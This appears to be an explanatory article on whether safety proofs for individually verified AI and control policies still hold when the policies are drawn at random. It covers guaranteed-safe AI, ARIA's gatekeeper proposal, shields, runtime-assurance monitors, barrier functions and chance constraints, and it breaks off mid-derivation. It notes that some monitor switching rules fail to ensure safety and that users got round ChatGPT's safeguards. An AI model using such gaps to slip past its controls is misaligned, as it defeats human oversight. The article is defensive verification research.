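# Which safety guarantees survive when individually verified AI policies are mixed at random

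## What a lottery over verified policies is

A lottery over policies is a way of running an AI system in which the operators write down several rules of behaviour, give each a probability, draw one at random, and let the system follow it until the run is over. Control theorists have used such lotteries for decades to solve planning problems with several limits at once. Some AI safety researchers want AI systems in critical settings to run only with a mathematical proof that they meet a stated safety standard, which raises the question of whether a lottery is proven safe when every rule in it is. The guarantee extends to the lottery for some standards, which takes one line of algebra to show, but not for others.

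### Policies, worlds and proofs

The usual name for a rule of behaviour is a *policy*. A policy fixes what the system does in each situation, where the situation may include everything that has happened so far, and it may leave some choices to chance. (Papers on verification mostly write "strategy" for the same thing.)

Proving much about a policy's effects requires a description of the world in which it acts. This is usually a *Markov decision process* (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions available in each state, and a probability distribution over the next state for every state and action. That distribution depends only on the current state and action, so the state has to include whatever matters about the past. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one complete run.

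A policy and an MDP together give every set of trajectories a probability. *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* (Main and Randour, 2025) describes how, starting with finite opening stretches of a run. The probability of each stretch is the product, over all its steps, of the probability that the policy picks the action taken and the probability that the world then moves to the next state. These probabilities determine the probability of any set of trajectories that a certifier is likely to ask about, such as all the runs in which a hospital loses power.

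A *requirement* is a formal statement of what the system must or must not do, including any threshold. Examples are "the hospital loses power with probability at most 0.001" and "no outage lasts longer than twelve hours". A *certificate* is a checkable proof that a policy meets a requirement in the world model. *Funded projects*, from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds research on such proofs, defines a proof certificate in nearly the same way, as an efficiently checkable argument that a controller, combined with a world model, satisfies its specification.

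### Guaranteed-safe AI

The proposal behind these certificates is called guaranteed-safe AI. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) build it from three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a certificate that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. They criticize present practice because testing can reveal a fault but cannot rule one out. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safety precautions within a day of release.

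Dalrymple and colleagues accept several kinds of guarantee, including a proof that the system always meets its specification, a sound upper bound on the probability that it does not, and an estimate of such a bound that converges as the verifier uses more computation. For the specification itself, they suggest forms such as a list of linear inequalities on the probabilities of reaching certain states. They also allow hyperproperties, which are conditions on a whole collection of runs that no test of a single run can settle. Because requirements can take such different forms, a certifier has to sort them before reusing any proof.

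In *Safeguarded AI*, the founding document of ARIA's programme of that name, Dalrymple (2024) turned the proposal into a workflow with a "gatekeeper". This is an AI system that lets another AI system act only within guardrails backed by a checked proof. He wanted a guarantee that, for every plausible starting condition of the environment, the share of unsafe trajectories stays below some percentage. Balancing electricity grids was one of his candidates for an early demonstration.

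A fair amount of this already exists for narrow controllers. Dalrymple and colleagues say that writing safety specifications is routine in automated controller design, and engineers have built adequate world models by hand for aircraft controllers. For AI systems that deal with people or whole economies, it is still a research goal. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists the necessary world models as still hard to construct.

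According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the £59m programme turned towards cybersecurity in a thesis updated in May 2026, and the agency dropped a planned second round of funding for cyber-physical applications. ARIA still lists grid balancing as a possible demonstration. Dalrymple told *The Guardian*, in an interview quoted in Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’*, that the science of reliable AI systems was "just not likely to materialise in time given the economic pressure".

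Dalrymple and colleagues concede that strong guarantees take highly specialised labour even for fairly simple properties of software. A lottery over verified policies is itself a policy, so a verifier could in principle check it from scratch, but would need a new proof every time someone changed the probabilities in the draw. A requirement is *inherited* if the lottery is sure to meet it with the same threshold whenever every policy in it does. For an inherited requirement, the policies' existing certificates are enough, whatever the probabilities.

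### Why anyone would mix

One reason to use a lottery is that stakeholders disagree about which policy is best. ARIA asked for "quantitative bargaining solutions" for stakeholders whose goals and risk tolerances conflict irreconcilably, in a funding call with a January 2025 deadline that appeared in an earlier edition of its *Safeguarded AI*. A lottery is an obvious thing for such parties to bargain over because they can adjust its probabilities by as little as they like, whereas there may be no available policy between one party's favourite and the other's.

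A small MDP from *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) illustrates this numerically. The system takes one of three actions and has two goals it might reach. For illustration, one party cares only about goal 1 and the other only about goal 2. The last two rows follow from the first three by averaging.

| Choice | Probability of goal 1 | Probability of goal 2 |
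|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Action 2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Action 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Even draw between actions 1 and 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Even draw between actions 1 and 3 | 0.55 | 0.25 |

Action 3 is better for both parties than a coin toss between their favourites. But suppose the first party requires a chance of at least 0.55 and the second requires at least 0.25. No single action meets both requirements, and the only lottery that does is an even draw between actions 1 and 3. Half the time, however, that draw selects action 1, which leaves the second party with a chance of zero.

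The other reason applies even without disagreement, when a planner must keep averages within limits. *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Chen, Dong and Wang, 2021) studies problems in which the planner minimises one expected cost while keeping others below set limits, as in scheduling hospital admissions or maintenance. Each expected cost is a linear function of the policy's *occupancy measure*, which records how often the policy is expected to visit each state and take each action there. With finitely many states and actions, the possible occupancy measures form a flat-faced solid whose corners correspond to deterministic policies.

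Without limits, some corner of the solid is always optimal, so one deterministic policy is enough. A limit cuts off part of the solid, and the best remaining point may lie on the cut, partway along an edge between two of the original corners. Such a point is a lottery over two policies. *Mixed Strategy for Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2016) explains that the controller mixes because it is solving a constrained problem. A poker player, by contrast, randomises to keep an opponent guessing.

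Main and Randour describe a commuter travelling during a rail strike that often delays the train. The commuter wants a better than 90% chance of reaching work within 40 time units and an average journey below 27 time units. A lottery between "always wait for the train" and "try the train twice, then cycle" achieves both, which no policy without randomness can do.

Such a lottery may need only a few policies. Main and Randour prove that if a problem tracks *d* quantities, all with finite expectations under every policy, then a draw among at most *d* + 1 deterministic policies can match the expected values that any policy achieves. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) gives a tighter bound for long-run average costs in its sensor-scheduling problem. There, one random choice at the start among at most *r* + 1 deterministic policies is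 enough, where *r* is the number of independent limits that bind at the optimum.

These theorems show that a lottery can meet limits that no policy in it meets alone, but only because one policy's surplus offsets another's breach. A certifier should not read them as safety results. Allowing a policy that breaches a safety requirement into the lottery is a separate decision. Inheritance is the opposite inference, from every policy meeting a requirement to the lottery meeting it.

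### The averaging identity

Everything about inheritance rests on one equation. Call the policies in the lottery its *components* and the probability of drawing each one its *weight*. With weights w₁, …, wₙ that add up to one, and with E standing for any set of trajectories,

P(E) = w₁·P₁(E) + w₂·P₂(E) + … + wₙ·Pₙ(E)

Here P(E) is the probability of E under the lottery, and Pᵢ(E) is its probability when component i runs. The equation follows from the law of total probability. In case i, the draw picks component i and the run then falls in E, which has probability wᵢ·Pᵢ(E). These cases exclude one another, so their probabilities add. Main and Randour take the equation as the definition of what a lottery over policies does.

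It holds when a single policy is drawn before the run and followed to the end. Other ways of mixing need separate analysis. The draw must also affect the world only through the policy it selects, and all the Pᵢ must come from the same world model with the same starting conditions.

Expected values average in the same way. Let f assign a number to each trajectory, such as the hours without power, and suppose its expectation is finite under every component. Then the expectation of f under the lottery is the weighted average of its expectations under the components. When f takes only the values 0 and 1, this is the equation above. The result extends to functions with finitely many values, which are weighted sums of 0–1 functions, and then to the general case by taking limits. Chen and colleagues use this average to compute the cost of what they call a "mixing policy".

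### Two policies for a power grid

Suppose a grid operator has two policies for dispatching power and picks one at random at the start of each month. Each month is one run. Policy A always schedules 5 hours of power cuts. Policy B schedules none, but any month it is used has a 5% chance of a 10-hour blackout.

| Policy | Mean hours without power | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 |
| B | 0.5 | 10 |

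B is ten times better on average, but A's worst case is half as bad. A clinic whose batteries last six hours would want A, while most households would probably take B. Neither preference is a mistake, so the two groups might well agree to choose between A and B at random.

With equal weights, the identity puts the chance of a 10-hour blackout at half of zero plus half of 5%, or 2.5% a month. This averages the two policies' probabilities, but in any actual month the operator follows only one policy, and either schedules the cuts or runs the 5% risk.

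Each policy produces a probability distribution over trajectories, and by the identity, the lottery's distribution lies on the line segment between A's and B's. Each requirement defines a set of acceptable distributions. If that set is convex, meaning that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its members, then any lottery between two acceptable policies is also acceptable, whatever the weights. If the set is not convex, a lottery between two acceptable policies can be unacceptable. The certifier therefore has to check, for each requirement on the operator's list, whether the lottery meets it whenever A and B both do.

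## Fix how and when the random choice is made

The averaging identity assumes that the operator draws one policy before the run and follows it to the end. Engineers and mathematicians also use "mixing" for three other procedures, which can combine two safe policies into an unsafe one. Before checking any requirement, the certifier therefore needs to know how the system makes its random choice.

### Four procedures called mixing

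Suppose a patient receives one dose at each of two steps. One policy gives drug X both times, and the other gives drug Y both times. Either course is safe, but no patient may receive both drugs. Mixing the two policies in equal parts can mean any of the following.

| Procedure | What the patient gets | Chance of combining the drugs |
|---|---|---|
| One draw before the run | X twice or Y twice | 0 |
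| A fresh draw at every step | XX, XY, YX or YY, equally likely | 1/2 |
| A single randomised policy with the lottery's occupancy measure | The same four courses, if the state does not record the first dose | 1/2 |
| Averaging the actions | Half a dose of each drug, twice | 1 |

Under every procedure, the patient gets an average of one full dose of X and one of Y, so a certifier who checked only average doses would see no difference between the procedures.

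In formal definitions, a mixture usually means choosing one policy at random for the whole run. In *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026), a mixture follows policy *i* with probability αᵢ. Huang, Yang and Liang (2022), in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL*, likewise let a mixture use one policy or the other for an episode, their word for a run. *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes* (2025) defines a mixture by the averaging identity itself, so any implementation that gives the trajectories the right probabilities qualifies.

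With a fresh draw at every step, the operator picks a component using the same weights each time and takes the action it prescribes. If the components' choices depend only on the current state, this is equivalent to averaging their action probabilities in each state. In *Constrained Markov games with transition probabilities controlled by a single player*, Altman, Sarkar and Solan (2007) average policies this way for the player who has no influence on the next state. For the player who does influence it, they average occupancy measures instead.

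Averaging the actions themselves is possible only when they are quantities, such as doses or steering angles. The average may be an action that no component policy would take.

### Keep the draw independent and do not repeat it

Even with a single draw, the identity requires weights that do not vary with the situation. Suppose half of all months are stormy, and a grid operator must keep the monthly risk of a blackout, averaged over stormy and calm months, at or below 5%. Policy C has an 8% risk in stormy months and none in calm ones, and policy D has the reverse. Each has an average risk of 4%, and so does a coin toss between them. But if the operator uses C in stormy months and D in calm ones, the risk is 8% every month. Each policy still runs half the time, so an auditor who only counted how often each one ran would find nothing wrong.

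Let p(s) be the probability of starting in situation s, and wᵢ(s) the weight of component *i* there. Then

P(E) = Σₛ p(s) · Σᵢ wᵢ(s) · Pᵢ(E | s)

This reduces to the averaging identity when the weights are the same in every situation. An operator can make the weights depend on the weather if each certificate holds separately in every starting situation, but C and D would both fail that test.

Redrawing after an unwanted result also changes the weights. In the earlier grid example, policy A always schedules 5 hours of cuts and policy B runs a 5% risk of a 10-hour blackout. Suppose the operator chooses between them with a fair coin, but tosses once more whenever the first toss selects B. A's weight then rises from 1/2 to 3/4. Mean hours without power go up from 2.75 to 3.875 a month, and the chance of the long blackout falls from 2.5% to 1.25%. An operator who instead redraws until satisfied,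 accepting component *i* with probability aᵢ each time it comes up, changes its weight from wᵢ to wᵢaᵢ / (w₁a₁ + … + wₙaₙ). Inherited requirements survive this because they hold for any weights. But the parties no longer have the lottery they agreed to, and figures calculated from the old weights no longer apply.

Redrawing in the middle of a run is more dangerous because it can produce trajectories that no component produces. If the software treating the patient restarts between the two doses and tosses the coin again, it combines the drugs half the time. The system therefore has to store the result of the draw where a restart cannot erase it.

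A certifier should also check where one run ends and the next begins. Suppose the certificates for A and B assume that each month starts with full reservoirs. If B leaves them empty, A may start the next month in a state that its certificate does not cover. Monthly draws then amount to a new draw at every step of one long run, with each step lasting a month. The operator must either restore the starting conditions each month or have each component verified from every state in which another might leave the grid.

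Components that learn from one run to the next raise a similar problem. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, restrict their theory to policies that reset their memory at the start of every trajectory, because other policies have no fixed occupancy measure. (Several copies of a system may also share one draw, which leaves each copy's averages alone but makes their outcomes rise and fall together.)

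### What a single randomised policy can match

To avoid storing the draw, an operator might use a single randomised policy that behaves like the lottery on average. Such a policy always exists in an MDP with finitely many states and actions and runs of fixed length. It can be a *Markov policy*, whose choice depends only on the current state and the step number.

Huang and colleagues take this result from a theorem that Eitan Altman published in 1999. They use it for lotteries over Markov policies. Piunovskiy and Zhang (2023), in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with a cemetery*, state a broader version, the Derman–Strauch lemma, which covers every policy, including those that depend on the whole history. The matching policy uses the lottery's own conditional probabilities. At step *n* in state s, it takes action a with probability

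πₙ(a | s) = P(state s and action a at step n) / P(state s at step n)

where P refers to the lottery. If the lottery never reaches s at that step, any action will do.

The proof is by induction. Both policies start with the same distribution over states. Suppose their distributions are the same at step *n*. By construction, the two policies are then equally likely to choose any given action in any given state. The next state depends only on the current state and action, so the distributions at step *n* + 1 are also the same.

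For a lottery, the formula amounts to Bayes' rule, which *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses to build its matching policy. A component's weight in state s is the probability that it is running when the system is in s. These weights can differ greatly from the original ones. Suppose one grid policy starts the month with a purchase that leaves reserves low with probability 0.9, and imports power if they are low. The other policy's purchase leaves reserves low with probability 0.1, and it cuts supply if they are low. Under an even lottery, reserves are low in half of all months, and the importing policy is running in 90% of those. The matching policy therefore imports with probability 0.9 when reserves are low, and cuts supply in 5% of months, as the lottery does. A fresh draw at each step would import with probability 0.5 when reserves are low, and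 cut supply in 25% of months.

The matching policy also has the same expected total reward or cost as the lottery, because expected totals are linear in the occupancy measure. This is true for any rewards or costs, including ones that vary with the step number, since the match holds at every step. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) rely on this in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. Their learning algorithm averages the occupancy measures of the policies it has run and returns one Markov policy that matches the average. Their safety limits apply to expected costs, over a whole run or at a particular step, so the returned policy meets them as well.

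Matching occupancy is much weaker than matching behaviour. Huang and colleagues call two policies "equivalent" if they have the same probabilities for every state and action at every step. This is enough for their safety limit, which bounds an expected total cost. But by this definition the safe drug lottery is equivalent to a policy that combines the drugs half the time, so a certifier should check what "equivalent" means before accepting one policy in place of another.

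Laroche and colleagues give an even smaller example, with one state and two actions, "continue" and "stop". Their original policy continues a fixed number of times and then stops. If it continues nine times, every run lasts exactly ten steps. If the replacement can depend only on the state and not on the step number, it must stop with probability 1/10 at every step to match the undiscounted occupancy measure. Its runs also last ten steps on average, but about 28% of them last more than twelve. The replacement can therefore violate a requirement that no machine runs for more than twelve shifts without a service, which the original policy always meets.

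### The two drugs again

Suppose the state in the drug example records only the step number. The lottery gives X half the time at each step, so the matching policy tosses a fair coin at both. Half of its patients get XY or YX. With weight w on the X policy, that share is 2w(1 − w), which is still 18% when w is 0.9.

No other policy of this kind can randomize and still guarantee that the drugs never meet. Let a be the probability of giving X at the first step and b the probability at the second. The drugs meet with probability a(1 − b) + b(1 − a), which is zero only if a and b are both 0 or both 1. Those two cases are the original policies.

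The lottery links the two doses, so anyone who knows the first also knows the second, even though the state is the same in every run. A policy that sees only the state chooses each dose separately, so it cannot reproduce this link. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2018) makes the general point that the actions of a mixture are no longer conditionally independent given the states.

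Adding the first dose to the state fixes this. The second step now has two possible states, "X given" and "Y given". Only the X policy reaches "X given", so the matching policy gives X there with probability one, and likewise gives Y in "Y given". The matching policy therefore chooses at random only at the first step and then repeats the same drug, which produces the same trajectories as the lottery, with the same probabilities.

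For any lottery over policies in an MDP, a single policy that uses the full history can produce the same distribution of trajectories. Piunovskiy and Zhang note that the trajectory distributions such policies can produce from a given starting state form a convex set, and the lottery's distribution is an average of members of that set. *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions* (2016) states that, with several decision makers, the set is convex if each of them can see all earlier observations and actions, and generally not otherwise. If a second doctor cannot see what the first one gave, and tosses a separate coin, the patient can again receive both drugs.

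The policy usually needs far less than the full history. *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (Kalagarla, Low and colleagues, 2024) adds only a small automaton that tracks what the requirement depends on. For the drugs it would need four states: no dose yet, only X so far, only Y so far, and both. The paper pairs each state of the world with each state of the automaton, and gives a reward of 1 if the automaton ends in an accepting state. The probability of meeting the requirement then equals the expected reward. A policy that matches the lottery's occupancy measure in this larger MDP therefore meets the requirement with the same probability as the lottery. It may still differ from the lottery in ways that the automaton does not track.

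Even without this repair, a certifier can use the match to rule out some behavior in the lottery. Laroche and colleagues prove that any opening stretch of a run that is possible under the original policy is also possible under its match. So if a verifier proves that the matching policy has zero probability of ever combining the drugs, the lottery has zero probability too. A proof about the lottery does not carry over to the match, because the match can produce runs that the lottery cannot, as with XY.

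### Why a fresh draw at every step can fail

*Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs* (2023) points out that, in a run of fixed length, the operator could make all of a Markov policy's random choices in advance by drawing an action for every state at every step. The resulting list is a deterministic policy, so the randomised policy behaves just like one such list drawn at random.

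In the drug example, tossing a coin at every step picks one of four policies, XX, XY, YX and YY, with equal probability, and only XX and YY have certificates. More generally, a fresh draw between two components at each of 100 steps selects one of 2¹⁰⁰ switching schedules, and the certificates cover only the two that never switch.

Switching is risky because a verifier may have checked a policy only from the starting state. The certificate then covers only the states that the policy reaches when it runs alone, and the policy may be unsafe in any other state. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three states. The system starts in state q₀. Controller S keeps it there, while controller U moves it to q₁ and then back to q₀ at the next step. Running either controller forever is safe, but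 if S takes over in q₁, it sends the system to an unsafe state.

Choosing one controller at random before the run never leads to an accident here. If the choice is made again at every step, with each controller equally likely, an accident is certain to happen eventually and takes six steps on average. Changing the probabilities only changes how long it takes, unless one controller's probability is zero.

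Miller and colleagues study runtime assurance, in which a monitor switches control from an untrusted controller to a safe one when danger is near. They point out that some popular switching rules do not guarantee safety, because inertia and delay may have made an accident unavoidable by the time the safe controller takes over. In their simulations, cars and aircraft sometimes violated the safety condition under two standard rules, one that simulates the near future and one that computes which states are reachable.

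Very rare switching does limited damage. Huang and colleagues consider a system that follows a given policy except at t chosen steps, where it takes a random action with probability ε. For any utility whose total over a run is at most one, the expected total changes by at most ε·t. The same bound applies to the probability of an accident, since the run is unchanged unless a deviation occurs. For example, a 0.1% chance of deviating at each of 20 steps raises the probability of an accident by at most 2 percentage points. For an even draw, ε is 1/2, so the bound reaches 1 at two steps and is useless from then on.

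*Combinations and Mixtures of Optimal Policies in Unichain Markov Decision Processes* proves that if several policies all achieve the best possible long-run average reward, mixing them state by state achieves it too. The result applies only to optimal policies, and the MDP must be *unichain*, which means roughly that under any fixed policy the system ends up in a single group of states that it keeps revisiting. The example with S and U doesn't meet this condition, because under S the system can stay forever in either q₀ or the unsafe state, depending on where it starts. The theorem also guarantees only the average reward, which can be optimal even if rare disasters occur.

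Averaging the policies' actions can cause an immediate failure. If a car is heading for an obstacle, one policy might swerve 20 degrees to the left and the other 20 degrees to the right. Either would miss the obstacle, but the average steering angle is zero, so the car drives straight into it. Averaging is safe only if every action between two safe actions is also safe, as when both policies brake and any force between theirs would stop the car in time. Miller and colleagues mention filters that blend the outputs of a safe and an untrusted controller, but these use a separate function to keep the result safe rather than relying on each controller being safe by itself.

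### Lists of safe actions for each state

An operator who needs to switch policies during a run can ask for a stronger proof. For example, the verifier can work out which actions are safe in each state. Verification researchers call a rule that allows several actions in each state a *permissive strategy*. A *shield* enforces such a rule while the system runs by blocking or replacing any action the rule does not allow.

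The proof needs a set R of states that contains the starting state and no unsafe states. Each state in R must have at least one allowed action, and no allowed action may have any chance of leading outside R. The system starts in R and every allowed action keeps it there, so by induction it never leaves, however it chooses among the allowed actions. This holds even if the choices are random or depend on the past.

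In the example with S and U, the list allows both controllers in q₀ but only U in q₁. An operator can then toss a coin at every step and use a shield that replaces S with U whenever the system is in q₁. This removes the accidents, but U now runs two-thirds of the time instead of half, which matters if two parties had agreed on an even split.

The operator's freedom depends on how the verifier constructs R. Miller and colleagues also study *recoverable sets*, which are sets of states where the safe controller S can keep the system inside the set from every state in it. Here the only such set is q₀ alone, so a rule that allows U only when it stays in the set would never use U. That is safe, but it also rules out a safe way of running U. Shields avoid this restriction by allowing any action after which some policy can still keep the system safe. Miller and colleagues note that constructing a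 shield requires a model of the system and can take a lot of computation, and that the shield has to stay in place during deployment.

Lists of this kind work for things that must never happen. If the requirement allows a small probability of failure, each action might be acceptable by itself while the risks add up over the run. The verifier then has to track the accumulated risk.

### One barrier function for all components

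A *barrier function* does this by assigning a number V(s) to each state, which works as an upper bound on the risk from there on. It has to meet these conditions:

- V is never negative, and it is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- In every safe state, whichever component chooses the next action, the expected value of V at the next step is no higher than its current value.

A quantity that never rises in expectation is a *supermartingale*. If a single function V meets both conditions for every component, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most V(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. This bound holds for any way of switching among the components during the run.

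To prove this, suppose the system is in a safe state s, and the operator picks component *i* with probability qᵢ, which may depend on everything that has happened so far. The expected value of V at the next step is the average of its expected values under the components, weighted by qᵢ. Each of those is at most V(s), so their average is too. If the run freezes as soon as it reaches an unsafe state, the expected value of V never rises, so it is at most V(s₀) at every step. Since V is at least 1 in unsafe states and never negative elsewhere, its expected value is at least the probability that an accident has already happened. That probability is therefore at most V(s₀) at every step, and so over the whole run.

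Suppose a run lasts 20 steps and, in every safe state, each component's next action has at most a 0.05% chance of leading straight to an unsafe state. In a safe state, let V be 0.0005 times the number of steps left. In an unsafe state, let V be 1. At each step from a safe state, the chance of an accident adds at most 0.0005 to the expected value of V, and having one fewer step left subtracts 0.0005, so V does not rise in expectation. V starts at 0.01, so the risk of an accident during the run is at most 1%, even if the operator changes components at every step.

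Separate barrier functions for the components are not enough to verify the mixture. In the example with S and U, the function for S can be 0 in q₀ and 1 in the other two states, and the function for U can be 0 in q₀ and q₁ and 1 in the unsafe state. Each proves that its own controller has zero risk. A shared function V must have V(q₁) ≥ 1, because S leads from q₁ to the unsafe state, and V(q₀) ≥ V(q₁), because U leads from q₀ to q₁. The bound on the risk is therefore at least 1, which guarantees nothing. This is the correct result, because switching from U to S can lead from q₀ to the unsafe state.

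If the components share a barrier function, the operator can redraw during the run or let the weights depend on the situation, and the bound on accidents still holds as long as each choice uses only what has already happened and each action comes from one of the components. The proof does not cover averaging a left swerve and a right swerve, because the result comes from neither component. For each new component, the verifier has to check the shared function against it in every safe state, and may have to find a new function. If the operator draws only once, before the run, the new component needs only its own certificate for the requirements that the mixture inherits from its components.

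## Carry over bounds on averages and probabilities, and check certainties in every policy

With a single draw before the run, a mixture inherits every limit on an expected value. Let f assign a cost to each trajectory, and suppose that its expected value under each component, Eᵢ(f), is at most c. By the averaging identity, the expected cost under the mixture is

E(f) = w₁·E₁(f) + … + wₙ·Eₙ(f) ≤ w₁·c + … + wₙ·c = c

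The last step holds because the weights add up to one. The same argument with the inequality reversed covers minimum expected rewards.

### Averages and probabilities

A probability is the expected value of a 0–1 function, so the proof also covers the probability of ever reaching a set of states, of reaching it within a given number of steps, and of avoiding it. *Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking* (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker, 2012) gives two typical limits: a network should lose a message packet with probability below 0.05, and its expected energy use should be at most 100 millijoules. If two policies each meet both limits, so does any lottery between them.

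The identity also gives the exact figure for the lottery. If one policy loses packets with probability 0.01 and the other with probability 0.04, a lottery with weights 0.75 and 0.25 loses them with probability 0.0175. Nobody has to verify the lottery itself, and if the parties change the weights, they only have to redo the sum. If the certificates give upper bounds instead of exact probabilities, as many do, the weighted average of the bounds is an upper bound for the lottery.

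Main and Randour note that discounted totals and long-run averages also have finite expectations under every policy, so limits on them carry over. Other totals can be infinite. If a cost is never negative and one component's expected cost is infinite, the lottery's expected cost is infinite too, however small that component's weight. A total that can diverge to plus infinity on some runs and minus infinity on others may have no expected value.

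A certifier also has to check which quantity a certificate limits. *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-Run Average Objectives* (Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues, 2011) describes a file server that gives a user a 20% chance of a 2,000 kB/s connection and an 80% chance of a 20 kB/s one. The expected speed of 416 kB/s may satisfy the administrator, but a user who needs at least 1,500 kB/s gets it only one time in five. Suppose a second policy gives everyone exactly 416 kB/s. Choosing between the two policies with equal probability gives the same expected speed, but only a 10% chance of a fast connection. If both policies meet the same bound on either quantity, the mixture meets it too, but a certificate for the average doesn't guarantee any chance of a fast connection.

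### Several limits at once

Since each limit carries over separately, a lottery meets a whole list of limits if every component meets the whole list. This is true of limits joined by "and", but not in general of limits joined by "or", which a later section covers. If different components meet different limits, the lottery can still miss some or all of them. In the earlier example from Etessami and colleagues, action 1 reaches goals 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.6 and 0, and action 2 reaches them with probabilities 0 and 0.8. If each goal must be reached with probability at least 0.5, action 1 meets the first limit and action 2 meets the second, but an even draw between them misses both.

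With weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ on the three actions, a lottery reaches goal 1 with probability 0.6w₁ + 0.5w₃ and goal 2 with probability 0.8w₂ + 0.5w₃. On a graph with one goal on each axis, the actions are the corners of a triangle and the lotteries fill it. A limit on either probability, or on a weighted sum of the two, is a straight line across the graph. If all three corners are on the acceptable side of the line, so is the whole triangle. For example, the two probabilities add up to at least 0.6 for each action, so they do for every lottery.

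The *Pareto curve* consists of the points where neither probability can rise without the other falling. Here it has two straight pieces. From action 2 to action 3, each extra percentage point for goal 1 lowers the probability of goal 2 by 0.6 points. From action 3 to action 1, it lowers it by 5 points. The third side of the triangle, between actions 1 and 2, is not on the curve because other lotteries are better for both goals.

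Negotiators can use the curve to see how much one party's demand reduces what the other can get. If the party that wants goal 1 insists on a probability of 0.2, the other party can get at most 0.68, from a lottery with weight 0.4 on action 3 and 0.6 on action 2. If the first party raises its demand from 0.5 to 0.55, the other party's maximum falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

To trace the curve in a larger model, Forejt and colleagues give each goal a weight, find the policy with the highest expected weighted score, then change the weights and repeat. With equal weights in the three-action example, the actions score 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, so the search finds action 3. It finds action 1 only if goal 1 has more than five times the weight of goal 2, and action 2 only if goal 1 has less than 0.6 times the weight of goal 2. The ratios 5 and 0.6 are the exchange rates along the two pieces of the curve. On their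 benchmarks, the method was up to 150 times faster than earlier methods based on linear programming.

Computing the whole curve exactly can be impractical. Etessami and colleagues construct models in which the number of corners grows faster than any polynomial in the number of states, even with two goals. They also prove that the curve can be approximated to within any fixed percentage in time polynomial in the size of the model.

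However, the Pareto curve covers every policy in the model, including those without certificates. A point on the curve may come from a lottery over policies that break some other requirement, so the parties should draw the curve using only the policies they have admitted.

This kind of analysis is called *multi-objective model checking*, and some of it produces certificates that a separate program can check. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and Klüppelholz, 2024) provides them for combinations of limits on reaching or staying within sets of states, and for combinations of limits on long-run averages. A certificate can show either that some policy meets the limits or that every policy in the model does. If it covers every policy, it also covers any lottery, even one with a fresh draw at every step, because a lottery is itself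 a policy. A certificate that some policy meets the limits is useful only for the policy it identifies.

### Safety over a whole run

In control engineering, a *joint chance constraint* limits the probability that a system leaves its safe states at any time during a run. Engineers also limit the probability that it is unsafe at each step. A limit of either kind that holds for every policy in a lottery also holds for the lottery, but the whole-run and per-step probabilities can differ widely.

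*Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2023) compares two hypothetical policies. The first has a 10% chance of becoming unsafe at the first of three steps and then stays unsafe. The second has a 20% chance of becoming unsafe, but only at the last step. Adding up the risks at each step gives 30% for the first policy and 20% for the second, even though the first is safer. For an even lottery between them, the sum is 25% and the true risk is 15%, so a certifier who averages the sums gets a valid but loose upper bound.

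Schmid and colleagues plot each policy's expected cost against its probability of staying safe throughout the run. They prove that lotteries can reach exactly the points in the *convex hull* of the deterministic policies' points, the smallest convex set that contains them all. By the averaging identity, a lottery's expected cost and safety probability are weighted averages of its policies' values, so its point lies in the hull. Conversely, any point in the hull is a weighted average of deterministic policies' points, and a lottery with those weights reaches it. The result holds for continuous states and actions as well as finite ones.

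They also state that two deterministic policies are enough for any point in the hull. This is true along its edge, where the best trade-offs are, but it can fail inside. In the three-action example, choosing each action with equal probability gives a point inside the triangle that no lottery over two of the actions can reach. Main and Randour's bound of *d* + 1 policies, which is three when there are two quantities, is the safe one to use.

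To minimise cost subject to a minimum safety level α, Schmid and colleagues mix a lower-cost policy with safety V₁, below α, and a higher-cost one with safety V₂, above α. They give the safer policy weight (α − V₁) / (V₂ − V₁), so the average safety is exactly α. The mixture does not inherit this guarantee from its component policies, because the lower-cost policy alone falls below α.

A limit on the probability of an accident also does not restrict what the system does after one. Schmid and colleagues simulate a fishery that must keep at least 13 units of fish throughout 100 steps with probability 0.75. Their optimal policy catches about 130 units, compared with 122 for an earlier method's policy, partly because it fishes whatever remains when a collapse is likely. They warn that such policies may be "controversial for many applications", because the limit concerns averages over many trials.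 If the operator cares how long the system stays unsafe, a limit on the expected number of unsafe steps would help, and a lottery over policies that each meet that limit also meets it.

### Limits that apply after an alarm

Some safety limits are conditional, such as "if an alarm sounds, harm follows in at most 5% of cases". *Quantitative Analysis of Information Leakage in Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems* (2011) gives the examples of the probability that dykes break given heavy rain, and that a component has failed given an error message. A conditional probability is a ratio, so the averaging identity doesn't apply to it directly. For harm H, alarm A and limit λ, the requirement is

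P(H and A) / P(A) ≤ λ

If the alarm has a positive probability, multiplying both sides by P(A) gives

P(H and A) − λ·P(A) ≤ 0

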